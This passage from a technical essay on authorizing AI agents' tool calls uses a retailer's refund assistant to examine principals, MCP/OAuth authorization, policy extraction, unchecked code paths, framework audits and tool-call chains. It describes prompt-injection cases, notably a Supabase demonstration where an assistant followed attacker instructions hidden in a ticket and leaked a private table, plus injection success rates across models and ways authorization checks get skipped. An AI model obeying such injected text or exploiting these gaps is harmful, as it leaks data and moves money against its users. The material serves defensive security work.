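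Software can sometimes verify the condition in advance. According to Zhou and Zhang, the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects must be written in a logic simple enough for a program to decide every question posed in it. The mapping α must also include every resource a call might touch, though it may include extra ones, and the tools must have no unchecked route to the outside. A support assistant that could run Python with network access would fail the last requirement.

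They propose *effect contracts* to supply the descriptions. A contract would list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make. A contract that lists effects the tool can't produce makes the check block legitimate calls, and one that omits real effects makes it miss violations. Contracts also go out of date when a tool's behavior changes. If `search_orders` began sending its queries to an outside search company, its name and arguments would stay the same, but each call would disclose customer data.

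### The choice of principal

A policy engine can apply the right rules to the right facts and still let Dana do things she isn't authorized to do, if it receives the wrong principal. The retailer can submit any of four principals: the service account, Dana, an identity for the assistant, or Dana and the assistant together. In the last case, the engine allows a call only if both Dana and the assistant are permitted to make it.

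Suppose the service account may refund anything, and the assistant's own identity may refund up to $200 in any region because it serves clerks everywhere. Dana asks for three refunds. The last is a partial refund on order 1002, a $620 order placed in the West region ten days ago.

| Principal | $90 on order 1003 (East) | $180 on order 1001 (West) | $300 on order 1002 (West) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | allow | allow | allow |
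| Dana | deny | allow | allow |
| Assistant | allow | allow | deny |
| Dana and the assistant | deny | allow | deny |

For order 1003, only the options that include Dana give the answer she would get from the refund button. The service account fails most obviously. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists failing to pass on the user's identity as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions. The architecture makes this mistake easy because back-end systems see only the MCP server's identity, as *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out. The study found insecure authorization in nearly half of the servers it examined.

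Making the call under the assistant's own identity gives a better record of what happened, but it also leaves Dana's region out of the check. This suits jobs that have no user, such as a nightly program that refunds canceled orders. Microsoft calls it "app-only access." With delegated access, by contrast, the application acts for a signed-in user, and both the application and the user need authorization.

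Submitting only Dana's identity applies R1 correctly. However, the order system's log would then show that Dana issued a refund, but not whether she clicked the button or a model misread a ticket. The retailer also couldn't give the assistant a lower refund limit than its clerks have.

### A service account and row-level rules

A 2025 demonstration involved Supabase, a company that provides databases for applications. Its databases support row-level security, which uses rules in the database to determine which rows each user can read or change. An application can therefore store all its customers' support tickets in one table while letting each customer see only their own.

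The team at General Analysis imagined a developer asking a coding assistant to list recent tickets. The assistant connected through an account that bypasses all row-level rules (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). One ticket contained instructions from an attacker. The assistant followed them, read a private table and copied its contents into the ticket, where the attacker could see them.

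Supabase's bilharmer (2025) disputed part of this account in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, writing that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, which remains fully enforced. He or she conceded that the MCP server had operated at a higher privilege, but wrote that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. The two descriptions are compatible because the database applied its rules to ordinary users but exempted the assistant's account. The rule text and the enforcement point were the same for everyone, but the decisions depended on which principal made the request.

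Passing on the developer's identity might not have prevented the attack. Someone who administers a database can usually read all of it, so the assistant could still have read the private table with the developer's permissions. Passing on a user's identity restricts the assistant only as much as that user is restricted. Willison notes that a read-only connection would have stopped the attacker from getting the data out, at least through the database. That restriction applies to the assistant no matter who is using it.

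### Combining the user's and the agent's permissions

The retailer can enforce both kinds of limit by combining the two sets of permissions. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* uses this rule for applications that act on behalf of users, so the effective permission is the intersection of what the user may do and what the application may do. In Microsoft's example, an application with permission to read all files in an organization acts for a user named Tom, and it can read only the files that Tom can already access.

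Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, build a similar rule for agents on top of an application's existing permissions. They argue that an agent shouldn't impersonate a user. It should have its own identity and act only under a user's delegation, which may expire, depend on conditions or limit how far the agent can delegate further. Their rule for any permission is roughly:

allowed = people allowed by the existing rule ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents delegated by those people)

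"In scope" means that the agent has an active session in the part of the organization that the resource belongs to. For example, suppose Bob is allowed to view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can view the folder too while it has a session in the engineering scope. It loses access when the hour ends or the session closes, without anyone editing the folder's permissions. The first term of the formula is the existing rule, which the framework never rewrites, so people's access doesn't change.

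The existing rule lets East clerks refund order 1003. Dana isn't an East clerk, so her delegation can't give the assistant access. But the result could change if one assistant with a single identity serves all clerks, and Omar, an East clerk, has also delegated to it and has an active session. The assistant would then be in scope for East orders and a delegate of someone who may refund order 1003. Both sets in Ibrahim and Li's rule contain agents, and neither identifies the clerk making the request, so Dana's request would apparently pass on Omar's authority. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, which the retailer can avoid by giving each clerk's assistant a separate identity or by checking Dana's own permission on every call, as Microsoft's rule does.

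### Tokens and scopes

Dana's identity must be passed from her login to wherever the check runs. Most systems use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. Dana logs in at an authorization server and agrees that the assistant may act for her. The server issues an access token, and the assistant's software attaches it to each request. The token usually carries *scopes*, labels such as `refunds:write` that limit what the application may do.

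As Ibrahim and Li observe, a scope records approval for a kind of action, while the server that holds the data still makes the authorization decision. The scope therefore doesn't define what Dana may do. If the order system treated `refunds:write` as sufficient permission to refund order 1003, it would repeat the error in the mail example, because the scope doesn't specify a region, amount or date.

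The retailer could add Dana's region and a $500 limit to the token. The 90-day condition can't be decided in advance, because it depends on the order. A token's contents are also fixed once the authorization server issues it. If Dana moves to the East region at noon, a token issued that morning will list her as a West clerk until it expires. Looking up her region for each request avoids this problem.

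### What the MCP authorization specification settles

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) adapts OAuth to connections between MCP clients and servers. The scheme is optional and covers servers that clients reach over HTTP. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should get its credentials from its environment instead.

Where the scheme applies, the client must send a token with every HTTP request, even within one session. The MCP server must verify that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it, and reject the token otherwise. For example, a token that Dana gave to a calendar service would not work at the retailer's refund server.

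They also mean that Dana's token, which is for the MCP server, doesn't automatically carry her identity any further. If the order system is a separate service, the MCP server needs another credential to reach it. With AWS's gateway, for example, callers authenticate with OAuth, while the gateway may reach the tools behind it with an AWS role or an API key. This can be safe if the gateway checks R1 for Dana before it makes the second connection. If it relies on the order system to apply R1, the order system needs reliable evidence that the request is Dana's.

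The specification leaves the decision about order 1003 to the retailer, but it defines a way for a server to report which scopes a call needs. A server may work out the required scopes from a call's arguments, so the refund server could look up order 1003, find that it belongs to East, and refuse the call with a message that the call needs the scope `refunds:east`. The client should then ask the authorization server for a new token with the extra scope and try again, a procedure called step-up authorization. Someone still has to program the refund server to connect East orders with that scope, and program the authorization server to refuse the scope to Dana. The specification does not cover the authorization server's implementation.

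Step-up authorization can weaken least privilege. When a client requests new scopes, it should also request the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. Over a long task, the assistant's token can therefore accumulate scopes that only one early call needed.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes guidance on MCP, describes the division of labor in similar terms. The authorization server establishes who the caller is and what they were granted, and the MCP server decides whether the token is valid there and whether "policy allow[s] this call". The July 2026 revision didn't change this division. Its six refinements, such as checking which authorization server sent a response, clarify how existing OAuth practice applies to MCP and introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts, according to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata,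 2026). That role seems right for a protocol that connects everything from calendars to refund systems.

### The argument for reuse

The case for applying existing rules to a model's calls has three premises:

1. The model is only another client of the application.
2. Users should gain no power by going through the model.
3. One rule set is easier to audit than two.

The application should check a model's calls against the rules that already apply to its users, with the user as a principal. Ibrahim and Li also give a practical reason for this: an agent can trigger too many kinds of action for anyone to list all the permitted ones, but an organization already has rules about who may access which resources. For example, an employee's AI assistant can inherit the employee's access to documents without anyone writing those rules again.

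I think R1 is a strong example for this argument because it is explicit and the server can check it. Many restrictions on clerks are implicit, or the server can't check them.

### Is the model only another client?

The server should not trust a model to stay within the rules, just as it should not trust a browser or any other client. But with an ordinary client, the screens and the person using them also restrict what happens, without any written rule.

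Suppose Dana's refund screen opens from a customer's ticket and lists only that customer's orders. She works on one customer at a time, so nobody wrote a rule limiting her to that customer, and R1 allows her to refund any recent West order. The assistant has no such screen. `search_orders` can return other customers' orders, and `issue_refund` accepts any order number.

The gap was always there, since a clerk with some technical skill could have sent the server a different order number, but the retailer was relying on clerks who mostly couldn't or wouldn't do this. Reuse is easier to defend if the retailer writes the missing rule and applies it to the button as well: a refund must be for the customer whose ticket the clerk has open. AWS gives a comparable rule for a clinic, in which clinicians may reschedule appointments only for their own patients. The server would have to get the open ticket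 from the ticket system, since a ticket number from the model wouldn't prove which ticket the clerk has open.

The speed at which people work also limits what they can do under a rule. R1 sets no daily limit, but if Dana can process 40 refunds a day, she can refund at most $20,000. An assistant that issued a $500 refund every two seconds would pay out $900,000 in an hour, and each refund could satisfy R1. A clerk might also stop at the tenth complaint from the same address, while a model may continue. AWS recommends rate limits, along with human review of operations that change data or move money. These are sensible additions, but a retailer that adopts them has accepted that its existing rules were incomplete for this client. A limit on total refunds also needs a record of earlier calls.

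### Should users gain no power?

*No added power* is the easiest premise to defend. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property rights and AI agents, includes it in the definition of delegation, under which an agent may exercise only the entitlements that the account holder already has, within the limits of the holder's authorization. If Dana could get a refund on order 1003 by asking the assistant, any clerk could get around the region limit the same way.

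However, the premise sets only a maximum, which is usually far more than a task requires. Sharma and Grossman describe one user who asks an agent to find a good flight and another who asks for room on a calendar. The agent buys a flight for the first and deletes existing events for the second. Both users were entitled to do these things themselves, so a check of their permissions would allow the agent's actions. Similarly, if Dana asked the assistant to deal with the broken kettle, the check would still let it refund every recent West order.

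Zhou and Zhang distinguish a principal's *authority*, everything it may do, from a *grant*, which delegates part of that authority to an agent for a task. Existing rules define Dana's authority but not which part of it she meant to delegate this morning, so a narrower policy for the task has to come from somewhere else. The premise also concerns only users, so it doesn't address a customer who hides instructions in a ticket.

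The existing rules are still worth keeping because, with them in place, an error in the task policy could expose only the orders that Dana may refund, rather than every order in the company.

### Is one rule set easier to audit?

Two copies of a rule can come to differ, and an auditor who finds a difference has to work out which copy is correct. Keeping a single copy avoids this problem. But applying the same rules requires the application to have a rule set that someone can read, and many applications don't have one.

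*Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications* (Zhang, Bali and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers usually spread access checks over many functions and database queries and never state the overall policy. After a few years, even the development team is unlikely to remember it. The researchers had earlier tried to write policies by hand for existing applications. They read documentation and source code and experimented with sample data, but still made mistakes. They found one of these, an omission that would have leaked sensitive data, only by chance.

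Ote is a tool that extracts a policy from applications written in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for websites. In one example, a page shows all grades in a course. The code looks up the user's role in the course, stops if the user has none or isn't an instructor, and otherwise fetches the grades. The corresponding policy lets users see their own roles and lets instructors see all grades in courses they teach. The policy uses the user's identity, which comes from the login, but not the course number in the web request, because the user can change that number. The same distinction applies to a region written by a model.

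### How Ote extracts a policy

Ote runs the application repeatedly with different inputs. On each run it records the database queries and the outcome of each condition that led to them. It then takes a condition, such as "the user is an instructor", and uses a solver to find an input that reverses its outcome, so the next run follows a different path. Researchers call this technique concolic execution. Finally, Ote merges the records into a list of *views*, database queries that together define the data a user may see.

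Web applications can have a very large number of paths through their code. Ote explored 217,543 for a single page of Autolab, a platform for managing course assignments. To reduce the number, it uses a language model to identify conditions that don't affect data access, and ignores them. Without this step, Ote had not finished exploring the five largest pages after ten hours. With it, Ote needed less than five hours for each of three applications. The resulting policies had 134 views for the social network diaspora, 144 for Autolab and 24 for a web development course called The Odin Project. These policies are small enough for people to review, though doing so would still take effort.

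Zhang and colleagues compared two of these policies with the ones they had written by hand. Their handwritten Autolab policy gave course assistants access to five types of records that the application reserved for instructors in disabled courses. It also failed to give instructors access to all attachments in their own courses. If the retailer had written its assistant's policy by hand, from memory and a reading of the code, the policy might also have allowed leaks and blocked legitimate requests.

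The extracted policy also exposed a fault in the application. Autolab is supposed to prevent students from downloading earlier exam submissions, but none of the relevant views contained a condition about exams. Years before, while adapting the code for their research, Zhang and colleagues had given a library the name `exam?` where it expected `exam`. As a result, the library made the exam test always return an empty value, which disabled the check even though it still looked correct in the source code.

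The rules an application applies can differ from the ones its developers intended. Autolab's developers meant to prohibit those downloads, but the modified program allowed them. A tool that gave a model access according to the program's actual behavior would reproduce the fault. Zhang and colleagues therefore want a person who understands the application to review the policy before anyone enforces it.

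A review could also find rules that only the screens enforce. Ote treats the contents of a web request as changeable by the user. If the retailer's server let clerks open any West order, the extracted policy would allow that, whatever the screen showed. A reviewer who expected clerks to be limited to the current customer's orders would see that the condition was missing.

The reviewer also has to decide which conditions matter. The diaspora policy had 39 views for user profiles, each covering slightly different circumstances. The researchers knew that most profile information was meant to be public, so they added four broader views, which made 36 of the 39 redundant. The original policy might have blocked an assistant from reading harmless information because no existing page requested it in that way.

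Zhang and colleagues accept that a capable enough coding agent might be able to read the source code and write the policy directly, but they would rather use agents for parts of Ote's process, such as flagging suspicious views. They reason that a reviewer can trace each of Ote's views to recorded queries and conditions, while a mistake in an agent's finished policy could be harder to locate. They also warn that people may approve a plausible policy without examining it properly, whether it comes from Ote or an agent.

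As it stands, Ote would be of limited use for R1. It extracts rules only for reading data, and a refund changes data. Zhang and colleagues expect similar techniques to work for other operations, but this would require extending the policy language and the algorithms. Ote's views also generally can't require that something be absent, as in "no earlier refund exists for this order". Ote leaves out comparisons between dates and times, so the 90-day limit could be missing from an extracted policy. It could help the retailer find out which orders and contact records Dana can see, but the retailer's programmers would still have to work out the refund rules by reading the code and asking the people who run the support desk.

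## Whether every privileged operation sits behind a check

Even if the retailer's programmers have worked out the refund rules and written R1 correctly, with Dana as the principal and the order's region taken from the database, R1 restrains only the refunds that the code submits to it. For a program, complete mediation is a question of *reachability*, or whether some possible execution leads from a given starting point to a given operation. Here, the question is whether any path leads from a tool's entry point to a privileged operation without passing a valid check.

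### A branch that skips R1

The handler for `issue_refund`, the function that runs when a call arrives, might look like this:

```
def issue_refund(caller, order_id, amount):
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    if order.paid_by == "gift_card":
        gift_cards.credit(order.card, amount)
        return "refunded"
    if not policy.allows(caller, "issue_refund", order, amount):
        return "denied"
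    payments.refund(order, amount)
    return "refunded"
```

Every execution that reaches `payments.refund` has first passed `policy.allows`. Programmers say the check *dominates* the operation. But if the customer paid with a gift card, the handler credits the card and returns before reaching the check, so Dana's assistant could refund $5,000 to a gift card for a year-old East order.

It is easy to overlook that the check is only in the branch for bank card payments. A search of the handler for `policy.allows` would find the check, and tests on orders 1001 to 1004 would give the right answers if those customers all paid by bank card. The programmers could move the check above the branch. They could also put it inside the functions that pay money out, so that other handlers can't skip it either.

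A check is valid only if it covers the current caller and the object that the operation will affect, and if a refusal stops the operation. Code that calls `policy.allows` and ignores the answer fails this test, as does a gateway in AWS's LOG_ONLY mode, which records decisions without enforcing them so that developers can try out policies on live traffic. If a retailer forgot to switch modes, the gateway would log refunds that the policy forbids but would not block them.

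One unchecked path breaks the guarantee, and a test examines only one path at a time. *Static analysis*, which examines code without running it, can consider all the paths. It also raises false alarms, because some of those paths can never occur in practice.

### Tool exposure, argument types and per-call authorization

The gift card handler at least contains a check. Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that connects a model to tools and runs the calls. Frameworks commonly supply two other controls: tool exposure and a check that the arguments have the right types. *Per-call authorization* is a decision on whether a known principal may make a specific call with its actual arguments. The table shows how each control handles four calls from Dana's assistant.

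| Call | Tool exposure | Argument types | R1 for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_customer(77)`, a tool the assistant lacks | stops it | | |
| `issue_refund(1001, "all of it")` | passes | stops it | |
| `issue_refund(1003, 90)`, an East order | passes | passes | stops it |
| `issue_refund(1001, 180)` | passes | passes | passes |

Only R1 uses Dana's identity and the order record.

Choosing which tools to show a model is an especially weak control when one tool does many things. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes `stripe_api_write`, a tool that the payments company offers to agents. It can create a refund, update a customer or delete a coupon, depending on its arguments. A developer who shows a model this tool exposes all of those operations.

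### An audit of three frameworks

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined whether frameworks check more than which tools are exposed to the model and whether arguments have the right types. The June 2026 audit covered LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of each at fixed versions and found that none had, by default, a deterministic check that examines the actual argument values before a call takes effect and denies the call if anything goes wrong.

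LangChain looks up the tool's name in a table, usually validates the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks that observe each call, but a callback's return value can't block it. LlamaIndex also looks up the name, then passes the model's arguments to the tool. If the name doesn't exist, the model gets a "not found" result and nothing records a security event. The Stripe toolkit lets developers choose which actions to offer and restrict the API key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and the payment as the model wrote them.

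To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built LangChain tools for an imaginary merchant and submitted a call to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own policy engine, checked the same call before it could run and blocked it because the new account wasn't on the merchant's list.

No model wrote that call, so the demonstration doesn't show how often models produce such calls. A separate test of 27 models gives some idea, using injected text that presented the unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. One person wrote the scenarios, and each lasted a single turn, so the averages may not apply to a real support desk.

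ScopeGate checks that its policy lists the tool, that restricted arguments have approved values, that the amount is within a ceiling, and that operations requiring a key to prevent accidental repeats include one. It blocked all 48 of Mellafe Zuvic's prepared attempts to get around it. One of those attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which only rejected amounts above the ceiling and so let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), which isn't above anything. The corrected version requires a finite number between zero and the ceiling. ScopeGate's lists stay fixed during a conversation, which is fine for payout accounts, but for R1 the retailer would need a list of every recent West order.

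LangChain has no information about clerks or regions, so it couldn't supply R1. At most, it could refuse to run privileged tools until the developer supplied a policy. Mellafe Zuvic therefore describes the audit's results as design gaps and doesn't report any as a vulnerability in a deployed product. If the retailer's order system checks every refund for Dana, a framework that forwards the call unchecked does no harm. But a developer who sees a list of permitted tools and a strict schema may wrongly assume that the authorization is done.

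### Changes since the audit

LangChain has extended its optional controls since June, but its release notes up to version 1.5 don't list a default check of argument values. Developers who want more control add *middleware*, code that runs between the steps of the agent's loop. LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* lists two kinds that can stop a tool call because of its content.

One kind of check pauses the agent until a person approves the call. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the developer lists the tools that need approval and can add a function that uses the call's arguments to determine whether to pause. A tool the developer forgot to list runs without approval, whereas a default-deny policy would block it.

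The function that decides whether to pause runs again when the agent resumes. If it now returns false, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the retailer pauses refunds requested outside office hours. The assistant requests one at midnight, and a supervisor rejects it at nine the next morning. The office is open by then, so the function returns false and the refund goes through. LangChain does warn that the function must return the same result for the same call.

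The other kind, called auto mode, is a beta feature of version 1.5. LangChain explains that a separate model classifies the calls the developer has selected, and the middleware blocks those the model judges risky. This may catch some strange calls, but it's a poor substitute for R1. A $90 refund doesn't look risky, and the call for order 1003 doesn't contain the order's region.

Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes default rules for API keys tagged "agent". When software with such a key tries to create a refund or a payout, Stripe's servers return an `approval_required` error and send the request to a human reviewer. From December 2026, Stripe's MCP server no longer accepts full-access keys or untagged restricted keys, although clients can still log in with OAuth. The server's documentation marks refunds as needing human confirmation.

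These rules apply whatever framework the agent uses, because Stripe applies them when it moves the money. An administrator can edit or delete them, though, and a developer who gives an agent an ordinary key and calls Stripe's main API directly wouldn't trigger the defaults for agents. The rules also serve a different purpose from R1. A rule can block all refunds above $500, but Stripe would need the retailer's staff directory to find out that Dana works in the West region.

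### Caller identity confusion

A check can run on every path to a privileged operation and still be invalid because it relies on a result established for a different caller. Suppose the retailer's refund server requires Dana to log in when she first connects and then sets a variable, `authorized`, to true. The handler tests this variable before every refund. If another program then calls the server, the variable is still true from Dana's login, and the server pays the refund.

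Huang and colleagues call this *caller identity confusion*. The attacker doesn't need Dana's password or token, only a way to send the server a `tools/call` message. In one real case, a server for the messaging service Slack logged in at startup with a powerful token and used it for every later call. Anyone who could reach the server could read and post messages under that account.

Their program MCPAuthChecker looks for this fault in the source code of MCP servers. It first has to find each tool's handler, the function that runs when the tool is called. MCP servers have no standard starting point like the `main` function in a C program. Some mark each handler with a label, some register tools in a list, and others assemble the list while running. MCPAuthChecker recognizes seven of these patterns. It uses CodeQL, a system for searching code by its structure, to match each tool name to its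 handler and to trace how values move through the server's code.

The analysis then follows every function call from each handler, including nested calls, to map everything the handler can reach. It marks sensitive operations, such as running a command, writing a file or contacting another service. On each path to one of these operations, it looks for an authorization check and records whether the check runs once at startup or on each call, and whether it depends on who is calling. In the gift card handler, it should find the unchecked path to `gift_cards.credit`.

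The code shows that the handler tests `authorized` but not whose login set it, because that depends on what has happened since the server started. When a path contains authorization code whose effect is unclear, MCPAuthChecker therefore starts the server and sends it real calls through a proxy. If a sensitive operation succeeds without an authorization error, the program concludes that the stored authorization was enough.

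### What the measurement shows

Huang and colleagues ran MCPAuthChecker on 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It found missing, cached or reused authorization in 2,846 of them (46.4%). Popular projects did no better, and the tool classified only about a third of servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars as secure.

The breakdown by type of fault lists 2,554 servers as secure. Together with the 2,846 that had faults, that makes 5,400, and the paper doesn't account for the other 737. If MCPAuthChecker couldn't classify them, the share with faults among the rest is nearly 53%. The types also overlap, apparently because one server can have several tools with different faults. About 1,280 servers had tools with no check at all, and about 240 had tools that logged in once and stored the result. The largest group, about 1,640, did check while running but relied on shared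 memory or applied the check inconsistently. A search for authorization code would therefore have made many of these servers look safer than they were.

MCPAuthChecker found 92% of the authorization logic in a sample of Python projects and 90% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false positive rates between 4% and 5%. These error rates are too low to overturn the result.

A more serious objection is that many MCP servers run on one person's computer and serve only that person. Under the MCP specification, such servers should take their credentials from their environment, so logging in once at startup is the expected design. The attack requires a server that an outsider can reach, and these servers have only one caller. Huang and colleagues examined source code, not deployments, so the 46.4% is best read as the share of servers that would be unsafe if several callers could reach them.

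Some privileged operations can be reached without a proper authentication check. In a preliminary review of 87 popular MCP projects, researchers found eight with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. The developers of two said others had already reported similar faults, and the developers of a third have since fixed theirs.

The analysis may also flag safe servers and miss unsafe ones. A refund server might do no checking itself and pass Dana's token to an order system that enforces R1. That design is safe, but MCPAuthChecker reads only the server's code and would presumably flag it. A handler that confirmed the caller was Dana and then refunded any order in any region would look secure, because the program tests whether a check depends on the caller and has no information about R1. In the live tests, a call may succeed because the server wrongly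 reused someone's login or because it correctly recognized the tester's own. Only a call from a second, unauthorized caller would distinguish these cases.

Huang and colleagues recommend tying each login to one caller and one connection, and checking every call against that record. Their sample code compares a stored client ID with a name the connecting client supplies. An attacker could supply the same name, just as a model can write "West" for an East order. The server has to take the caller's identity from a verified token instead.

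### Effects that a tool does not advertise

Even a correct check on every code path covers only the effects that someone thought to check. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool called `write_file`, described as "Writes `content` to file at `path`". The code first sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service, then writes the file. A policy engine that receives the path and the content can approve the write without any sign that the tool also contacts the network, which may be a leak for a company working on secret code.

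MCP lets a server annotate its tools, including with a hint that a tool is destructive. LangChain's *Changelog* (2026) suggests using this hint to decide which tools need human approval. But the tool's developer writes the hint, and a developer who forgot to mention the metrics in the description may well forget them in the annotations.

Adam and colleagues would derive the description from the code instead. Static analysis follows the paths from the tool's entry point and collects every call that touches files or the network. The result is a *synopsis*, a short list of effects and the inputs that influence them. For `write_file`, it contains three entries:

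```
input(path)    -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

The last line reveals the metrics. The server sends the synopsis to the user's client program when the client connects. Before each call, a policy engine in the client compares the effects listed in the synopsis with the user's policy. The engine could allow the tool for an open-source project and refuse it for a secret one.

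The synopsis isn't detailed enough to determine where the tool may write. A user might allow changes only inside a workspace folder, but the path isn't known until the model makes a call. Judging by the code alone, the tool could write anywhere, so a conservative engine would have to refuse every write. The tool's developer can fix this by wrapping the ordinary write function in a small sandbox. The client sends the permitted folder's path with each call, and the sandbox checks that the actual path is inside that folder just before it writes.

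This gives the developer a job that Adam and colleagues don't trust them to do properly, so a second pass of the static analysis checks that every effect goes through a sandbox and that nothing in the tool changes the client's settings on the way. Effects outside a sandbox stay marked as unprotected in the synopsis, and the engine rejects them unless the policy explicitly allows them.

The researchers tried this on a tool server for programmers. They recorded three sessions with Claude models and made two versions of each, one with only the effects the user intended and one with a harmful addition, such as the hidden metrics. They then replayed the sessions under four kinds of protection.

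| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Synopsis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Synopsis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The three sessions demonstrate the idea but give little evidence of how often it would work. The researchers supplied a suitable policy for each session, so the test didn't include the difficult task of writing one. Their analyzer handles only Rust, a language whose strict types make effects easier to trace. Many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, for which the analysis would have to reject more harmless calls. A client would also need proof that a remote server is running the code that the analyzer examined. Remote attestation can provide this proof using special hardware, but the prototype includes only the analyzer, the sandboxes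 and a modified client.

The synopsis would be a useful addition to R1 for the retailer. If someone added code to `issue_refund` that sent customers' details to an advertising company, R1 would still approve the refund, but the synopsis would list a new network effect. The synopsis couldn't replace R1, because it lists general effects such as writing to the network. A $90 refund and a $9,000 refund made through a payment company's web interface are the same effect, sent to the same address.

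### Where to put the check

Mellafe Zuvic argues that the same policy engine can sit inside the agent's program, in a separate program beside it, or at a central gateway, and that the placement doesn't matter as long as every call with side effects passes through the engine. The retailer could also put the check in the order system's *endpoint*, the address where it receives all refund requests, including those from the button. Making sure every call is checked is the hard part, because each placement misses a different set of calls.

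| Enforcement point | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Order system's endpoint | Refunds from the button, the assistant or a script | Code inside the order system that bypasses the endpoint, and actions of other services |
| Agent middleware | Calls that the framework runs for that agent | Other agents, direct requests and tools on the model provider's servers |
| Gateway | Calls from every agent that goes through it | Tools inside the agent's program, direct requests and hidden effects of tools |

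The endpoint gives R1 the widest coverage. It can read the order records, and it can stop a script that a coding tool wrote as well as a call to `issue_refund`. A nightly program that writes directly to the order database would bypass it, and so would the gift card branch. The retailer doesn't control the endpoint of an email service or a payment company, so there it can use only the rules that the provider offers, such as Stripe's approvals.

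Middleware can read the conversation, which helps with rules about what the user asked for, but each team has to install and configure it for each agent. NeuralTrust, a security company, sells middleware for LangChain with separate settings for different parts of the loop. According to its documentation, developers should enable the setting for tool calls if a policy must stop a call before it runs, which adds a round trip to each call. An agent can therefore have the middleware installed while its tool calls go unchecked. The order of the components also matters, because if one changes a refund's amount after another has checked it, the check no longer applies to the call that runs.

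A gateway covers many agents with one configuration, and it is the natural choice for tools that the retailer didn't write. But it checks only the calls that pass through it. If the assistant's program also holds a password for the order system, a developer can bypass the gateway by calling the order system directly. AWS's service can store the credentials for the systems behind the gateway, and if the retailer kept them only there, a direct call would fail to log in.

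The gateway also has to deliver the caller's identity intact to any endpoint that relies on it. In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) studied 833 fault reports from MCP projects. The faults they describe include session identifiers that an intermediate layer removed and settings that a server accepted but didn't enforce. Reading a policy wouldn't reveal either fault.

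For refunds, the retailer should therefore enforce R1 in the order system, at a point that every branch paying out money must pass through. The gateway should be a second check, which can set narrower limits for the assistant. If an outside company delivers the email, the gateway may be the last place the retailer can enforce R2, so the assistant's program must have no other way to reach the mail service.

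## Which chains of tool calls remain possible

Suppose the retailer has closed every gap in its code, so that the order system checks each refund against R1, the gateway checks emails against R2 and contact changes against R3, and no path avoids these checks. A series of permitted calls can still produce a result that no rule would have permitted in one step, because one call can change the facts that a later check relies on. Finding such a series is also a reachability problem, but the paths run from tool to tool instead of through the code of one tool.

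### The tool-call graph

A *tool-call graph* has a node for each tool, and an edge from one tool to another if the first tool's result can provide input for a call to the second or lead to one. In the support assistant, `search_orders` has an edge to `issue_refund` because the search returns the order number needed for a refund. A *source* is a tool through which the data of interest enters, and a *sink* is a tool through which that data can do harm. If the retailer is worried about leaks, `search_orders` is a source and `send_email` is a sink. If it is worried about instructions hidden in tickets, `read_ticket` is the source, and every tool that sends or changes something is a sink.

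The security company Invariant Labs builds such a graph in a method it calls toxic flow analysis. It labels each tool by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out, then scores the sequences of tool calls that would violate security.

If an ordinary program passes a search result to a refund function, some line of code does so, and an analyst can find it. An agent's code has no such line. The model writes each call from the whole conversation, so any earlier result might affect any later argument. Analysts therefore commonly assume that the model can connect any result to any later call. Under this assumption, the five tools have 25 edges, including one from each tool to itself. Leaving out connections that the model seems unlikely to make would be risky, because attackers write prompt injections to make the model do unlikely things.

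*AgentFlow* (2026) describes an analyzer that applies much the same assumption to an agent's source code. It reports a risk when text from a prompt can reach an agent's context, the program lets that agent run a sensitive tool, and the context may enter the tool's arguments. Dana's assistant would meet these conditions for `issue_refund`, `update_contact` and `send_email`. The analysis can rule out this risk for a second agent without access to those tools, but it provides little information about an agent that needs them for its work.

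### The cost in false alarms

The worst-case assumption covers every connection between the listed tools, but it produces warnings for almost any useful agent. A support desk has to answer tickets, so `read_ticket` followed by `send_email` occurs in normal sessions. The retailer can't learn what to fix from a warning about that pair, because making those calls is part of the assistant's job.

*Firefly* (2026), which generates practice tasks for tool-using models, shows roughly how much the worst-case assumption overcounts. It links two tools when one's output is usable as the other's input. Matching data types proved too coarse, since two text fields may be unrelated, so a language model judged the candidate pairs. This left about 83,000 edges, an average of 88 successors per tool, which implies about 940 tools. Linking every tool to every other, as the worst-case assumption does, would give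 nearly 890,000 edges, more than ten times as many. Even the smaller graph contains hundreds of thousands of four-tool chains from a typical starting tool.

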